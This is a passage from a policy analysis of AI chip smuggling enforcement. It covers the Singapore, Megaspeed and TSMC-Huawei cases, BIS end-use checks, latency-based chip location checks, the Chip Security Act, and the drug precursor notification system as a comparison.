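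### Singapore: 917 servers in 41 sales

Singapore's case over false claims to server suppliers has grown to five people and six companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. The new defendants include Shi Bingzhe, a Chinese citizen who was a director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial. Prosecutors say the two companies bought 917 servers with restricted Nvidia hardware from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025. At $250,000 each, the servers would be worth around $230 million.

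The alleged lie came at the first sale (route 1), when Aperia and other firms obtained servers from their suppliers. The 41 transactions were resales (route 2). Prosecutors allege that Superphi and NJ Global Financial had reason to believe the servers were linked to criminal activity by Aperia. Superphi faces six charges and NJ Global Financial 35, one for each purchase.

A rule requiring a declaration at every change of holder would have required 41 declarations in this case, averaging about 22 servers each, even if the servers never left their warehouse. Aperia would have had to reveal its customers, lie about them, or file nothing, in which case its supplier's declarations would have shown a growing stock of servers in Aperia's name.

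Singapore's home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, told reporters in March 2025 that the authorities had begun their own investigation of this case after an anonymous tip-off. The informant may have been an employee, a rival or a disappointed customer, and a declaration system would not necessarily have revealed the same facts.

### Megaspeed: what happened after delivery?

Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, bought $4.8 billion worth of AI chips between June 2024 and February 2026, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in The Rakyat Post's *Nvidia Chip Controversy With Malaysian Links, But MITI Says No Probe Yet* (2026). The chips went to data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia that appeared to serve customers in China. This raised suspicions of both onward shipment (route 2) and remote use (route 5), which leave very different records. Nobody has yet proved that Megaspeed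 diverted any chips.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had inspected its sites over the previous six months and found no evidence of illicit transfers, according to The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed's unit*. In November 2026 it hired an American law firm to count its chips and review its compliance with US export rules. A full count could help explain the gap of about 50,000 between the number of chips it reportedly imported and the number Nvidia had catalogued, provided the lawyers compare serial numbers with the suppliers' lists.

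The US Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring possible chip diversion, according to a joint statement with the Department of Justice (2026). The statement did not describe the activity or the data. Commerce asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June it inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean police, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The Department of Justice then took over the criminal investigation.

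The request to Nvidia shows that, months after becoming suspicious, Commerce still needed the manufacturer's files to establish who had sold what to Megaspeed. The "no sell" decision is also hard to reconcile with the New York Times's report that Megaspeed bought chips until February 2026. If both are right, the company may have obtained chips from server makers or resellers for eight months after the decision. If each sale had been declared to the government, it could have checked this without asking Nvidia.

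As of 17 November 2026, the two departments had announced no charges against Megaspeed. *Nvidia, Employees Subpoenaed in DOJ Probes Into Illegal AI Chip Exports* (2026), an article on the conservative opinion site RedState, relays a CNN report that Justice Department sources expect more charges against people tied to the company. CNN also reported that prosecutors had subpoenaed Nvidia and some of its employees in connection with both Megaspeed and Supermicro. The attorney general said the subpoenas did not mean Nvidia had done anything wrong.

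Police in Singapore are investigating whether servers were sent on from Malaysia to another destination, contrary to what the companies had declared in Singapore. The servers had passed through Singapore on their way to Malaysia without entering the local market, according to the home affairs ministry in CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion*. The police can therefore check the declared destination with Malaysia, but this will work only if Malaysia can tell whether the servers stayed there.

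On 10 November, Malaysia's minister for investment, trade and industry said the ministry had no evidence against Megaspeed's local unit, Speedmatrix, and was not investigating it. On 13 November, the ministry announced that it was working with customs to determine whether Speedmatrix had re-exported any chips. It added that it had "never cleared" either company, and that its visits to data centres were routine monitoring. The prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, has said there is no evidence of Megaspeed's hardware leaving the country.

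Malaysian police have been conducting a wider investigation since April 2025 into whether smugglers used the country as a transit hub, according to Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin*. The home minister, Saifuddin Nasution Ismail, would not say whether police had found evidence of diversion or whether they were investigating Megaspeed.

The New York Times used trade data to find more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology to Speedmatrix between June 2024 and June 2025. Malaysia did not issue its directive on AI chip exports until 14 July 2025, after all of those shipments had arrived. Anyone who re-exported the servers before that date had to file only an ordinary customs entry, which would be hard to connect with the original import.

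### TSMC: a chip inside a Huawei processor

Evidence of a disguised designer (route 4) came from examining a chip. In 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronics apart, examined Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor and found silicon made by TSMC. US rules had barred TSMC from making such chips for Huawei since 2020. In October 2024 Reuters reported that the silicon matched an order from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and that TSMC had stopped supplying Sophgo. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. BIS put Sophgo on its trade blacklist in January 2025.

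The quantities were far larger than in the server cases. Government sources told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than two million of these pieces of silicon. TSMC knew the size of each order and the customer's name, but foundries did not yet have to report these to the US government every quarter. A report would have named Sophgo rather than Huawei, but it might still have led an official to ask where a little-known designer was selling two million large processors.

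A teardown can prove which factory made a chip, even if every document is false. But someone must first obtain the finished product, and by then the foundry may have delivered most of the order. A teardown would also be of little help with an Nvidia server in a Chinese data centre, because the chip's maker is already known. Investigators would need the serial number and a record of who was supposed to have the server.

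### How the cases came to light

Less detail is public about other prosecutions. In October 2026, prosecutors charged Greg Lui, the owner of a Californian computer company, with smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024. He allegedly used paperwork that listed a false final destination, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. The article also mentions nine people indicted in Taiwan over exports of Nvidia B300s.

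In August 2025, the US Department of Justice accused Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang of illegally exporting chips through their own company for almost three years. The department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes another case, an alleged attempt to buy chips from a Californian hardware company and ship them to China through Thailand. During an attempted purchase, the seller is the party best placed to notice something wrong.

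The table below also includes the October 2026 seizure at Kuala Lumpur airport. It omits the source of detection where the announcements or press reports of the charges did not give one.

| Case | Routes | What someone declared | What exposed it | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper | 1, 3 | False buyers to suppliers; false goods in US export filings | A logistics firm's information; an employee for the second shipment | Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty; two others charged |
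| Supermicro servers | 1, 2 | False end user to the manufacturer | Not given | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw denies the charges |
| Singapore servers | 1, 2 | False claims to suppliers | Anonymous tip | Five people and six companies charged |
| Megaspeed | 2 or 5 suspected | Destination in Singapore declarations, now under investigation | Commerce Department monitoring, method undisclosed | No charges announced by 17 November 2026; company denies wrongdoing |
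| TSMC silicon in Huawei chips | 4 | Another company as the customer, to TSMC | Teardown | Sophgo on US trade blacklist |
| Lui | 1, 2 | False destination in paperwork | Not given | Charged |
| Kuala Lumpur airport | 3 | "Electronic components" to customs | Customs seizure | Goods seized |

Officials may also have reasons to hide how they found a case. The Gatekeeper complaint contains only enough evidence to justify an arrest, and a case that appears to start with a tip may have started with an intercepted message or a bank's report. Readers therefore can't use the table to work out what share of diversion each method finds.

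Known smuggling cases can differ from undetected ones because investigators catch some methods more often than others. Suppose that half of all schemes use false export filings, and that investigators catch 30 per cent of those but only 10 per cent of the rest. Of 100 schemes, they would catch 15 with false filings and five without. False filings would then appear in three-quarters of known cases but only half of all schemes. These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

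The sample probably also overrepresents large schemes. The prosecutions above mostly involve tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, while the 50 shipments that C4ADS found in trade records averaged about $268,000, roughly the price of one server. A small reseller needs fewer helpers, and its orders are less likely to alarm a compliance team, so small shipments could be common and still rarely lead to prosecution.

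American prosecutors also find it easier to build a case when the goods, the money or the suspects pass through the United States. In both Gatekeeper and the Supermicro case, all three did. A server made in Taiwan, sold to a Malaysian company and resold to a Chinese one may have no such connection to the United States.

The cases also concern old conduct. Lui's alleged shipments ended in 2024, about two years before his arrest, and Supermicro's alleged scheme began in late 2023. Anyone who changed methods after the first arrests, or after BIS tightened its rules for Malaysia and Singapore in November 2026, would probably not appear in court records before 2028.

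## What do end-use checks and location checks find, and what do they miss?

A false invoice can satisfy a supplier even if the servers are not in the buyer's data centre. BIS can check the buyer's account by sending an official to look, which is called an end-use check. A location check tests remotely where a chip is. Neither relies on the seller's word, so either might expose a diversion that a dishonest declaration would hide.

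### How BIS checks a buyer

A pre-licence check takes place before the goods leave, while BIS is considering a licence application, and tests whether the buyer is a genuine company that could use them. A post-shipment verification takes place after delivery and tests whether the buyer still has the goods and uses them as declared. Checks follow five steps, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), an internal review of checks related to Russia and Belarus.

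1. BIS analysts choose a target. They search shipping records, licence records and intelligence reports for risky goods, buyers and destinations. Much of this is manual work in spreadsheets, and each analyst does it differently. One searched for shipments that were 12 months old, while another went back as far as five years.
2. The analysts notify the host government, the company or both, and BIS arranges the visit with the US embassy. The company may therefore know in advance that somebody is coming.
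3. An officer goes to the place where the goods should be. Before the visit, analysts try to get the licence, the export filing, the air waybill and the invoice from the exporter. The officer looks for the goods, asks how the buyer uses them and collects evidence such as photographs. For an AI server, the best test is to compare its serial number with the manufacturer's list.
4. The officer recommends a rating and a supervisor decides. "Favourable" means that the buyer is complying with the rules. "Unfavourable" means that there are signs of a violation, such as diversion to another user. "Unverified" means that the officer couldn't complete the check, perhaps because the company had no office at its address or refused access.
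5. The analysts follow up on bad results. They put the parties on an internal watch list, so that new licence applications get a closer look, and open an investigative lead if the result was unfavourable.

The first step depends on what is in the records. A server flown from Taiwan to Malaysia before November 2026 often had no US filing to search, so an analyst could have learned of it only from intelligence, a tip or a company's own files.

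Export control officers, who are BIS staff posted at embassies and consulates, make most of the visits. Elsewhere BIS sends agents from the United States on trips of about two weeks, usually between May and September, or asks a diplomat to make the visit. These details come from a report on firearms exports by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The travelling agents may not know the country as the diplomats do, but the diplomats generally have no investigative experience.

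A host government can delay a check by not agreeing to a date, or stop it by refusing access. Under a policy BIS adopted in October 2022, if a government prevents a check on a company for 60 days, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Unverified List, a public list of foreign parties whose legitimacy it could not confirm. After another 60 days without a check, BIS starts the process of moving the company to the Entity List, a trade blacklist.

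Exporters can't use licence exceptions to supply a company on the Unverified List, and they need a signed statement from that company before shipping goods that require no licence. The Entity List is harsher. According to Export Compliance Daily, BIS added 26 companies and people to it in one round, some for evading end-use checks. BIS required a licence to supply them with any item covered by its rules, with a presumption of denial.

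The 2022 policy may have helped increase post-shipment verifications in China. BIS approved 62 for China and Hong Kong in fiscal year 2022 and 238 in 2023, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). China also lifted its pandemic travel restrictions in that period, so the increase can't be attributed to the policy alone.

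A failed check often had no public consequence. Of the 94 unverified checks in the Russia and Belarus audit, only eight led to a listing on the Unverified List. In one case, a company supposedly based in Hong Kong had no premises there and did not answer BIS's request. The officer recommended listing it, but the analyst never nominated it, which supervisors blamed on staff turnover.

### How many checks, and how many bad results?

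The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. These included 54 pre-licence checks and 1,786 post-shipment verifications, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. The total covers all kinds of goods, so it doesn't show how many of the checks were on AI chips. A 2025 change to US export law requires BIS to report to Congress on end-use checks every year, as Akin's *Department Of Commerce Required To Annually Report Export Licensing Information To Congress* (2025) explains.

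Export control officers carried out about 88 per cent of the checks. BIS had 12 of these officers overseas in June 2025 and wanted 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). With 12 officers, that is roughly 135 checks each a year, or more than two a week, on top of liaison with foreign governments and events for local companies. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, his testimony as head of BIS, Kessler (2026) asked Congress for enough money to increase the number of enforcement officials overseas from 25 to 65.

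The report's passage on end-use checks does not give the share with unfavourable results, but the Russia and Belarus audit does for an earlier period. Of 676 checks in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, 544 were favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified. BIS cited a figure of almost 20 per cent as proof that the checks work, but that figure combines the unfavourable checks (5.6 per cent), in which officers found signs of a violation, with the unverified ones (13.9 per cent), which they failed to complete.

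Post-shipment checks cover a tiny share of exports. The China audit counted 642 verifications against 9.3 million exports to China and Hong Kong over five years, or one for every 14,600 exports. BIS objected to a similar comparison in the Russia audit, arguing that most American exports are outside its jurisdiction or pose little risk. The objection is fair, since goods such as soya beans don't need inspection. A more useful figure would be the share of AI server deliveries that BIS checks.

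Even the checks that BIS approved did not always happen. The China audit found that 99 of the 642 records were still open, and in 23 of those nobody had made the visit. BIS managers learned of this from the auditors, because their case system sends no reminder when a check is overdue. In the other 76, analysts had not added the parties to the watch list after 13 bad results and had not opened an investigative lead in five cases where they should have.

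Checks can also come too late. BIS guidance allows 14 days for a pre-licence check and 60 days for a post-shipment verification, counted from the request. GAO found that records stayed open for an average of 159 days for pre-licence checks and 91 days for post-shipment verifications, although these figures include the supervisor's review and the visit itself may have been much earlier. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that $510 million worth of servers left for China in about three weeks.

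### Why a failure rate isn't a diversion rate

The State Department has a comparable programme for weapons, called Blue Lantern, with checks before licensing, between licensing and shipment, and after shipment. More than a third of the cases it closed in fiscal year 2024 were unfavourable, according to *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems* by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The share fell to less than a third in 2025, according to the firm's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*.

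Officials choose which cases to check because something looks wrong, so these figures don't mean that buyers divert a third of American arms exports, or that they divert weapons more often than electronics. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 buyers divert their goods, which is 2 per cent. If officials check the 50 buyers who look most suspicious and 10 of them are diverting goods, the checks will show a diversion rate of 20 per cent. Better intelligence would raise that figure even if the amount of smuggling stayed the same. A fall from one year to the next is also hard to interpret, because compliance may have improved or officials may have chosen different cases.

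A bad result may not mean that goods were diverted. A pre-licence check can prevent diversion by exposing a sham buyer before anything leaves the country. A result may be unverified because a ministry did not cooperate or the company has moved. A favourable result shows only that the goods were there, or seemed to be, on the day of the visit.

### Five visits to fifty sites

Random visits would allow officials to estimate a diversion rate, but they would need many of them. Suppose a country has 50 data centres with covered chips, and the operators of five have sold all of theirs to smugglers. Officers pick five different sites at random. The first visit has a 45 in 50 chance of finding a full site. If it does, 44 of the remaining 49 sites are full, and so on. The probability that all five visits miss is

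45/50 × 44/49 × 43/48 × 42/47 × 41/46 ≈ 0.577

so the probability of finding at least one emptied site is 1 − 0.577, or about 42 per cent. Ten visits would raise it to 69 per cent, and it would take 18 to reach 90 per cent.

Checks miss chips that are diverted after the officers visit. If only two sites are empty when the officers come and the other three operators sell their chips a month later, the chance of finding any diversion falls to 19 per cent. Operators can also make an empty site look full, as the Supermicro defendants allegedly did with replica servers.

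| Emptied sites | Chance that five random visits expose at least one |
|---|---|
| Five, all before the visits | 42% |
| Five, all before the visits, but each visit to one has an even chance of being fooled by replicas | 23% |
| Two before the visits, three after | 19% |
| Five, all after the visits | 0% |

A second round of visits would detect some of the cases in which chips leave a site after the first inspection, provided that operators couldn't predict the visits. If officers never return to a site that has passed inspection, its operator can sell the chips with little fear of another check.

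Good information helps more than a few extra visits. If officials knew that the five emptied sites were among a particular 20, five visits to sites on that list would have an 81 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. Tips, power records or declarations could help officials draw up such a list.

Random sampling works much better inside a data centre. An officer with the serial numbers of 1,000 servers can pick 20 at random and ask to see them. If a tenth of the servers are gone, there is about an 88 per cent chance that at least one of the 20 will be missing. The check takes an afternoon rather than a week, but the list of serial numbers must come from someone other than the operator, who could otherwise show the officer whichever machines were left.

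### How signal timing limits where a chip can be

A location check can be done far more often than a visit. A trusted computer at a known location, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the result. The signature identifies the chip, and the random number prevents anyone from preparing the reply in advance. The server measures how long the exchange took.

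No signal travels faster than light, and in optical fibre it covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so

maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after 8 milliseconds, the chip is within 800 kilometres. That range includes Kuala Lumpur but not China, whose southern coast is about 2,000 kilometres away. Even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, the chip could be at most 1,200 kilometres away.

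The calculation gives only a maximum distance. Cables take detours, and routers and the chip's own calculations add time, so the chip is usually much closer than the limit. A reply after 25 milliseconds would place the chip within 2,500 kilometres of the server, a range that includes both Malaysia and southern China. Using several landmark servers narrows the area, because the chip must be within the maximum distance from each one. The method is weaker near borders. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, so a server there would need a reply within about 2 milliseconds to rule out a chip on the Chinese side.

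Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software that works on this principle. It measures the communication delay between a chip and Nvidia's servers, and customers can also use it to monitor how their chips are running. Nvidia planned to offer it first for its Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. An honest data centre could use the software to prove where its chips are, but installation is voluntary, so a smuggler could leave it out. If Nvidia's other customers all used it, a refusal to install it might be a reason for an on-site check.

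A location check would miss a sale to somebody in the same building or a rental to a restricted company, because the chip doesn't move. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor. A government would need to know who holds the chip and who the customers are, as well as where it is.

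### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require location verification for covered chips within 180 days. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025), a discussion draft by a Republican congressman from Michigan, is a version with a one-year deadline. It would require a covered chip to have a "chip security mechanism" before anyone exported it, re-exported it or transferred it within a foreign country.

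That mechanism can be a signal test, regular on-site audits, or certificates from American companies that keep their chips under secure control. The draft applies only to products marketed for AI data centres. It doesn't oblige the Commerce Department to require new hardware for location checks, or a "kill switch" that could turn a chip off remotely.

The draft also contains a duty to report diversion. Anyone with a licence or other authorisation to ship covered chips would have to inform BIS promptly after obtaining credible information that a chip

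- is somewhere other than the place named in the application;
- has gone to a different user;
- has been the target of tampering or attempted tampering.

As with Malaysia's notice duty, the exporter reports only when it learns of a problem, so the absence of a report doesn't prove that a chip is still in place. The exporter's reporting duty also wouldn't cover sales that need no authorisation.

Another clause, which comes closer to a declaration, would let the Commerce Department keep a record of each covered product's location and current end user, and require authorised exporters to supply the information. The drafters had not decided how this would work, and left a bracketed question in the text about what record exporters would have to maintain.

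In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a group of export-control bills, including measures on advanced chips, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). A committee vote only sends a bill to the full House, so it does not show that Congress had enacted the Chip Security Act by December 2026. The terms above come from the 2025 texts, and a later version could differ.

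### Objections and replies

Critics cited by CSIS argue that a state such as China could defeat location checks with relays or artificial delays. Relays are a serious problem for checks that rely on an internet address, because a relay in Malaysia can give a chip in China a Malaysian address. They are less of a problem for checks that time the chip's reply, because the relay still has to pass the question to China and wait for the signed reply, which takes at least 20 milliseconds. An artificial delay can only make a chip look farther away than it is.

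Location checks still have two weaknesses. A smuggler who extracts a chip's secret key can put the key in another machine in Malaysia and answer the checks from there. CSIS notes that the Senate bill doesn't explain how to verify a location after someone has broken into the protected part of the chip. A smuggler can also delay the replies until officials can't use them to confirm the chip's location. Officials would therefore have to treat persistently slow replies as a reason to investigate, even though some would come from honest customers with poor connections.

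Opponents also worry that software that contacts an outside server gives hackers a new way in. Supporters reply that the check needs only a software update or a change to the chip's driver, and no user data. The timing test requires only a random number and a signature, so designers could keep the program small and open it to inspection. That would reduce the risk but not remove it. A program that also sent back details of the chip's workload would be harder to defend.

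Foreign buyers may distrust the chips regardless of what the software does. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, and Nvidia denied that the chip had any backdoors. CSIS expects such suspicions to help rival suppliers. Huizenga's draft does not require a kill switch, which addresses the fear of remote shutdown, but buyers would still have to reveal their location to a foreign company or government. An approximate location, such as within 800 kilometres of Singapore, would reveal less than a street address.

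The network of landmark servers for such a scheme does not yet exist. CSIS estimates that 100 to 500 servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, plus less than $1 million for a firmware update. That is little compared with the price of the chips, since $12.5 million would buy only 50 eight-chip AI servers. The deadlines may be harder to meet. CSIS says major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years, although schemes that need only software could be ready sooner.

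Location checks are hardest to interpret when a chip stops replying. The chip might be in China, in a storeroom or behind a firewall. Some data centres have no outside internet connection for security reasons, and the largest cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once. Officials could ask the owner to switch the chip on and connect it, or send someone to look, but they would first need to know who the owner is. If ownership has changed since the first sale, the manufacturer may not be able to tell them.

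## Did advance notification stop the diversion of drug precursors?

Drug precursors are the chemicals that traffickers turn into heroin, methamphetamine, fentanyl and other drugs. Many also have ordinary uses. Pseudoephedrine, for example, is used in cold medicines as well as to make methamphetamine. Governments therefore can't simply ban these chemicals. Instead, the exporting government sends the importing government a pre-export notification (PEN) before a shipment leaves. If the buyer is a front, officials in the buyer's country can say so while the chemicals are still in the seller's warehouse. Advance notification of AI chip shipments would depend on the same kind of warning.

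### From the export application to the reply

The duty to notify comes from Article 12 of the United Nations convention of 1988 against illicit drug trafficking. The convention has two lists of precursors, Table I and Table II, which together contained 51 chemicals at the end of 2024. A government that wants to know about incoming Table I chemicals makes a formal request. From then on, any member state that exports one to that country must first send its officials:

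- the names and addresses of the exporter and importer and, when available, the consignee;
- the name of the chemical and the quantity;
- the expected point of entry and date of dispatch;
- any other information the two countries have agreed to exchange.

By November 2024, 122 governments had requested notifications, many of them for Table II chemicals too, according to the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB) in *Precursors, chemicals and equipment frequently used in the illicit manufacture* (2025). INCB is the independent UN body that monitors the drug treaties. Since March 2006 it has run PEN Online, through which governments exchange these notifications. The exporting company deals only with its own government, which passes the details to the importing country's government. Officials there then check whether the buyer exists, has a permit and could plausibly use the chemical.

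The convention sets no deadline for a reply and doesn't say what happens if none comes, so exporting governments have set different rules. EU law gives the importing country 15 working days, after which the exporting member state may release the shipment if nobody has warned against it. China requires a letter of non-objection before companies can export certain chemicals to certain countries, so those shipments can't leave without a reply. The EU rule avoids delays when an importing government is slow to respond, but it is less safe than China's when that government doesn't read its messages. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2025) accompanies a proposal to replace the EU's precursor regulations, so the EU rule may change.

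Importing governments have viewed 85 per cent of the roughly 500,000 notifications sent through PEN Online since its launch, according to INCB's *Precursor and chemical trends in illicit drug manufacturing* (2025). That leaves about 75,000 unopened. INCB is particularly concerned about Africa, where some registered authorities don't look at their notifications regularly or at all.

Because an objection under the convention doesn't cancel a shipment, the exporting government has to use its own law to hold the goods while officials in the two countries work out what is wrong.

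The United States also requires a company that imports or exports more than a set amount of a listed chemical to file Form 486 with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) at least 15 days in advance. The form covers the parties, the chemical, the quantity, the ports and the dates. DEA can waive the 15-day wait for a company's regular customers, but the company must still file the form. DEA can also suspend a shipment that it thinks traffickers may divert.

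Two later additions to the US rule matter for resold goods. An importer must name the customer who will receive the chemical next, and if that sale falls through, it must file again before selling to someone else. The company must also file a return declaration within 30 days of the transaction, describing what happened. DEA can then compare the planned transaction with the reported one, although both documents come from the same company.

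### What objections mean

Governments sent about 34,400 notifications in the year to 1 November 2024. According to Mishra, in *UN drug alert stops shipment*, they used the system to monitor more than 34,000 planned shipments in 2025. (INCB's slides give a lower figure for the calendar year 2024, nearly 28,000 shipments, without explaining the difference.)

Importing governments objected to about 2,750 notifications in the year to November 2024, or 8 per cent of the total, up from 5 per cent a year earlier. INCB reports that most objections were administrative, and exporting governments later released most of the shipments because they found no evidence of a crime. The objection rate is therefore a poor measure of how often traffickers tried to divert chemicals, just as a failed end-use check doesn't prove diversion.

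Administrative problems can be hard to tell from suspicious ones. In 2023 Indian authorities stopped two shipments to Yemen, totalling nearly a tonne of pseudoephedrine, after an objection that the wrong office had issued the import permits. In May 2024 Kenya objected to a 500-kilogram shipment from India because the importer had no permit. A missing permit may mean that the paperwork is late or that the buyer is a fraud, and someone has to make inquiries to find out which.

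The clearest success came in March 2025, when authorities used PEN Online to stop three tonnes of 1-boc-4-piperidone, a fentanyl precursor. Traffickers could have made an estimated 1.4 to 3.3 tonnes of fentanyl from it, according to the UN Information Service's *International cooperation through the drug control conventions has helped people* (2026). The chemical had been on Table I only since 3 December 2024, and before that date the convention did not require the exporting government to notify anyone of such a shipment. The press release doesn't name the countries or explain what made officials suspicious, so outsiders can't judge whether an ordinary licence check would also have stopped it.

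Notifications also give officials a record of normal trade. In the year to November 2024, exporters planned to ship almost 30,000 litres of safrole, an ecstasy precursor, more than 100 times the usual yearly total. Nearly all of it was in one shipment to a country that had not been a major importer. INCB noticed the increase and checked with the governments involved.

Another comparison is with a country's annual legitimate requirement, the government's own estimate of how much of a precursor it needs to import. By November 2024, 185 governments had provided at least one estimate, but more than 45 countries and territories had some estimates over ten years old. Romania's estimate for raw ephedrine rose from 1 tonne in 2021 to more than 8 tonnes in 2022. It fell to zero after police in four countries broke up a group that had made at least 4.7 tonnes of methamphetamine. A Romanian company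 had supplied the group with tablets designed to make the ephedrine easy to extract.

INCB thinks the company's own orders may have caused the increase. If so, a shipment to the company would have looked normal compared with Romania's estimate, because the estimate already included the criminals' demand. A government could make the same mistake if it judged chip imports by the capacity a data centre's operator claimed.

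INCB also organises short operations in which many countries examine the same trade at once. In Operation Pseudonym, which began in October 2024, 60 countries and territories spent three months checking lawful shipments of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine and tracing suspicious ones back to their source. INCB planned to publish the results in its report for 2025.

### The tonne that never reached Libya

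In January 2024 France sent a notification for 500 kilograms of ephedrine and 500 kilograms of pseudoephedrine bound for Libya. The exporter and importer appeared to be new to the trade, the amounts were large, and other countries had earlier reported suspicious shipments to Libya. INCB contacted the countries concerned. Libyan officials found that the import permit was forged and objected through PEN Online before France's deadline.

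By then the French authorities had released the shipment, after receiving an email, supposedly from an official at Libya's health ministry, confirming that the order was genuine. The shipment never arrived in Libya, and there is no record of it leaving the European Union. INCB believes the chemicals were diverted inside the EU.

The notification worked as intended because it reached an official who could recognise the forgery. France could have avoided the loss by accepting a reply only through PEN Online, which requires an account, and by holding the goods until the deadline had passed, which the advance notice allowed but did not require.

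The case also exposes a gap in the convention, which doesn't require the importing government to confirm that a notified shipment arrived. If Libya had never replied, the record would have shown that a tonne of ephedrine was sent to Tripoli with no objection.

### Where traffickers found chemicals instead

Notified trade and seizures can look very different, as INCB's figures for five precursors show:

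| Chemical | Drug | Notified trade, November 2023 to November 2024 | Seized worldwide, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ephedrine and pseudoephedrine | Methamphetamine | About 1,800 tonnes | Over 15 tonnes |
| Potassium permanganate | Cocaine | Over 33,000 tonnes | Over 148 tonnes |
| Acetic anhydride | Heroin | About 0.8 billion litres | 23,695 litres |
| ANPP | Fentanyl | 2 grams | Over 580 kilograms |
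| PMK ethyl glycidate | Ecstasy | No duty to notify before December 2024 | Over 42 tonnes |

Governments notified one another of 17 tiny shipments of ANPP for laboratories, while the United States and Mexico seized hundreds of kilograms. INCB suspects that unregistered companies or a grey market supply the chemical. Whoever supplies it is operating outside the lawful trade that PEN Online monitors.

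Some traffickers switched to chemicals that weren't on the lists, including designer precursors, which manufacturers make specifically to get round the controls and which usually have no lawful use. Ecstasy makers, for example, can use several esters of the same acid. The acid and its methyl ester have been on Table I since November 2019. In 2023 governments seized less than 2.5 tonnes of those two and more than 42 tonnes of the ethyl ester, PMK ethyl glycidate, which was still unlisted. The ethyl ester and six others joined Table I in December 2024, five years after the methyl ester.

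The same thing happened with amphetamine and methamphetamine. Governments seized nearly 56 tonnes of another acid and its esters in 2023, the year before the international listing. China now controls every ester of that acid, so a manufacturer can't avoid the Chinese rules by making the ester with a different alcohol. INCB had seen no new substitute by November 2024, but the international listing had not yet taken effect.

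Because designer precursors have no lawful market, their makers hide them. German and Hungarian authorities each stopped a falsely described shipment of more than 11 tonnes of PMK ethyl glycidate going from China to the Netherlands. German officials found other shipments labelled as "non-dairy creamer" or "electronics". Later, Hungary and Germany seized more than 40 tonnes of precursors from China after a two-year investigation, according to Euro Security's *Europol*. A notification system can't catch goods that nobody declares truthfully, such as precursors labelled as electronics or Nvidia boards labelled as "Adapter Group".

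Other traffickers buy chemicals that never cross a border. Most known diversion of acetic anhydride now starts in domestic trade. In August 2024 thieves in the Netherlands took a tank container holding 27,000 litres, more than governments had seized worldwide in all of 2023. Police later recovered 15,000 litres. Most of the potassium permanganate that cocaine makers use also seems to come from inside the country where police seize it. Under chip controls, these would be in-country transfers, which an export notice doesn't cover.

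Traffickers can also avoid notification by using medicines. The convention doesn't control tablets and capsules containing pseudoephedrine the way it controls the raw chemical, so exporting governments don't always send notifications for them. Seizures of these medicines reached nearly 1.8 tonnes in 2023, more than four times the amount in 2018.

In one Indian case the medicine itself was fake. Officials seized 3.96 million capsules bound for South Sudan, each supposed to contain 120 milligrams of pseudoephedrine, and the samples they tested contained none. Police arrested the manufacturer's director on charges of diverting 475 kilograms, which is almost exactly what the capsules should have held:

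3,960,000 capsules × 0.12 grams ≈ 475 kilograms

The capsule count and the label would have matched any declaration. Only a laboratory test exposed the fraud, much as only a close inspection would distinguish a working AI server from the replicas in the Supermicro case.

Common markets widen the gaps. Governments don't treat a sale between two EU countries as international trade, so once a chemical is inside the EU, a company can send it from France to Czechia without a pre-export notification (PEN). Free trade zones are another weak point, and INCB made a separate effort in 2023 to alert governments to diversion through them.

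### Sharing warnings about unlisted chemicals

INCB responded to the new substitutes in October 2022 by launching PEN Online Light, a voluntary version of PEN Online for chemicals that are not on the convention's tables. Most of these chemicals are on an INCB watch list, according to UNODC, the UN drugs and crime office. By November 2024, 15 exporting governments had sent almost 1,700 notifications to 66 countries and territories. Importers objected to about 13 per cent of them, a higher share than in the compulsory system. Most of the objections were over common industrial chemicals such as caustic soda and acetic acid.

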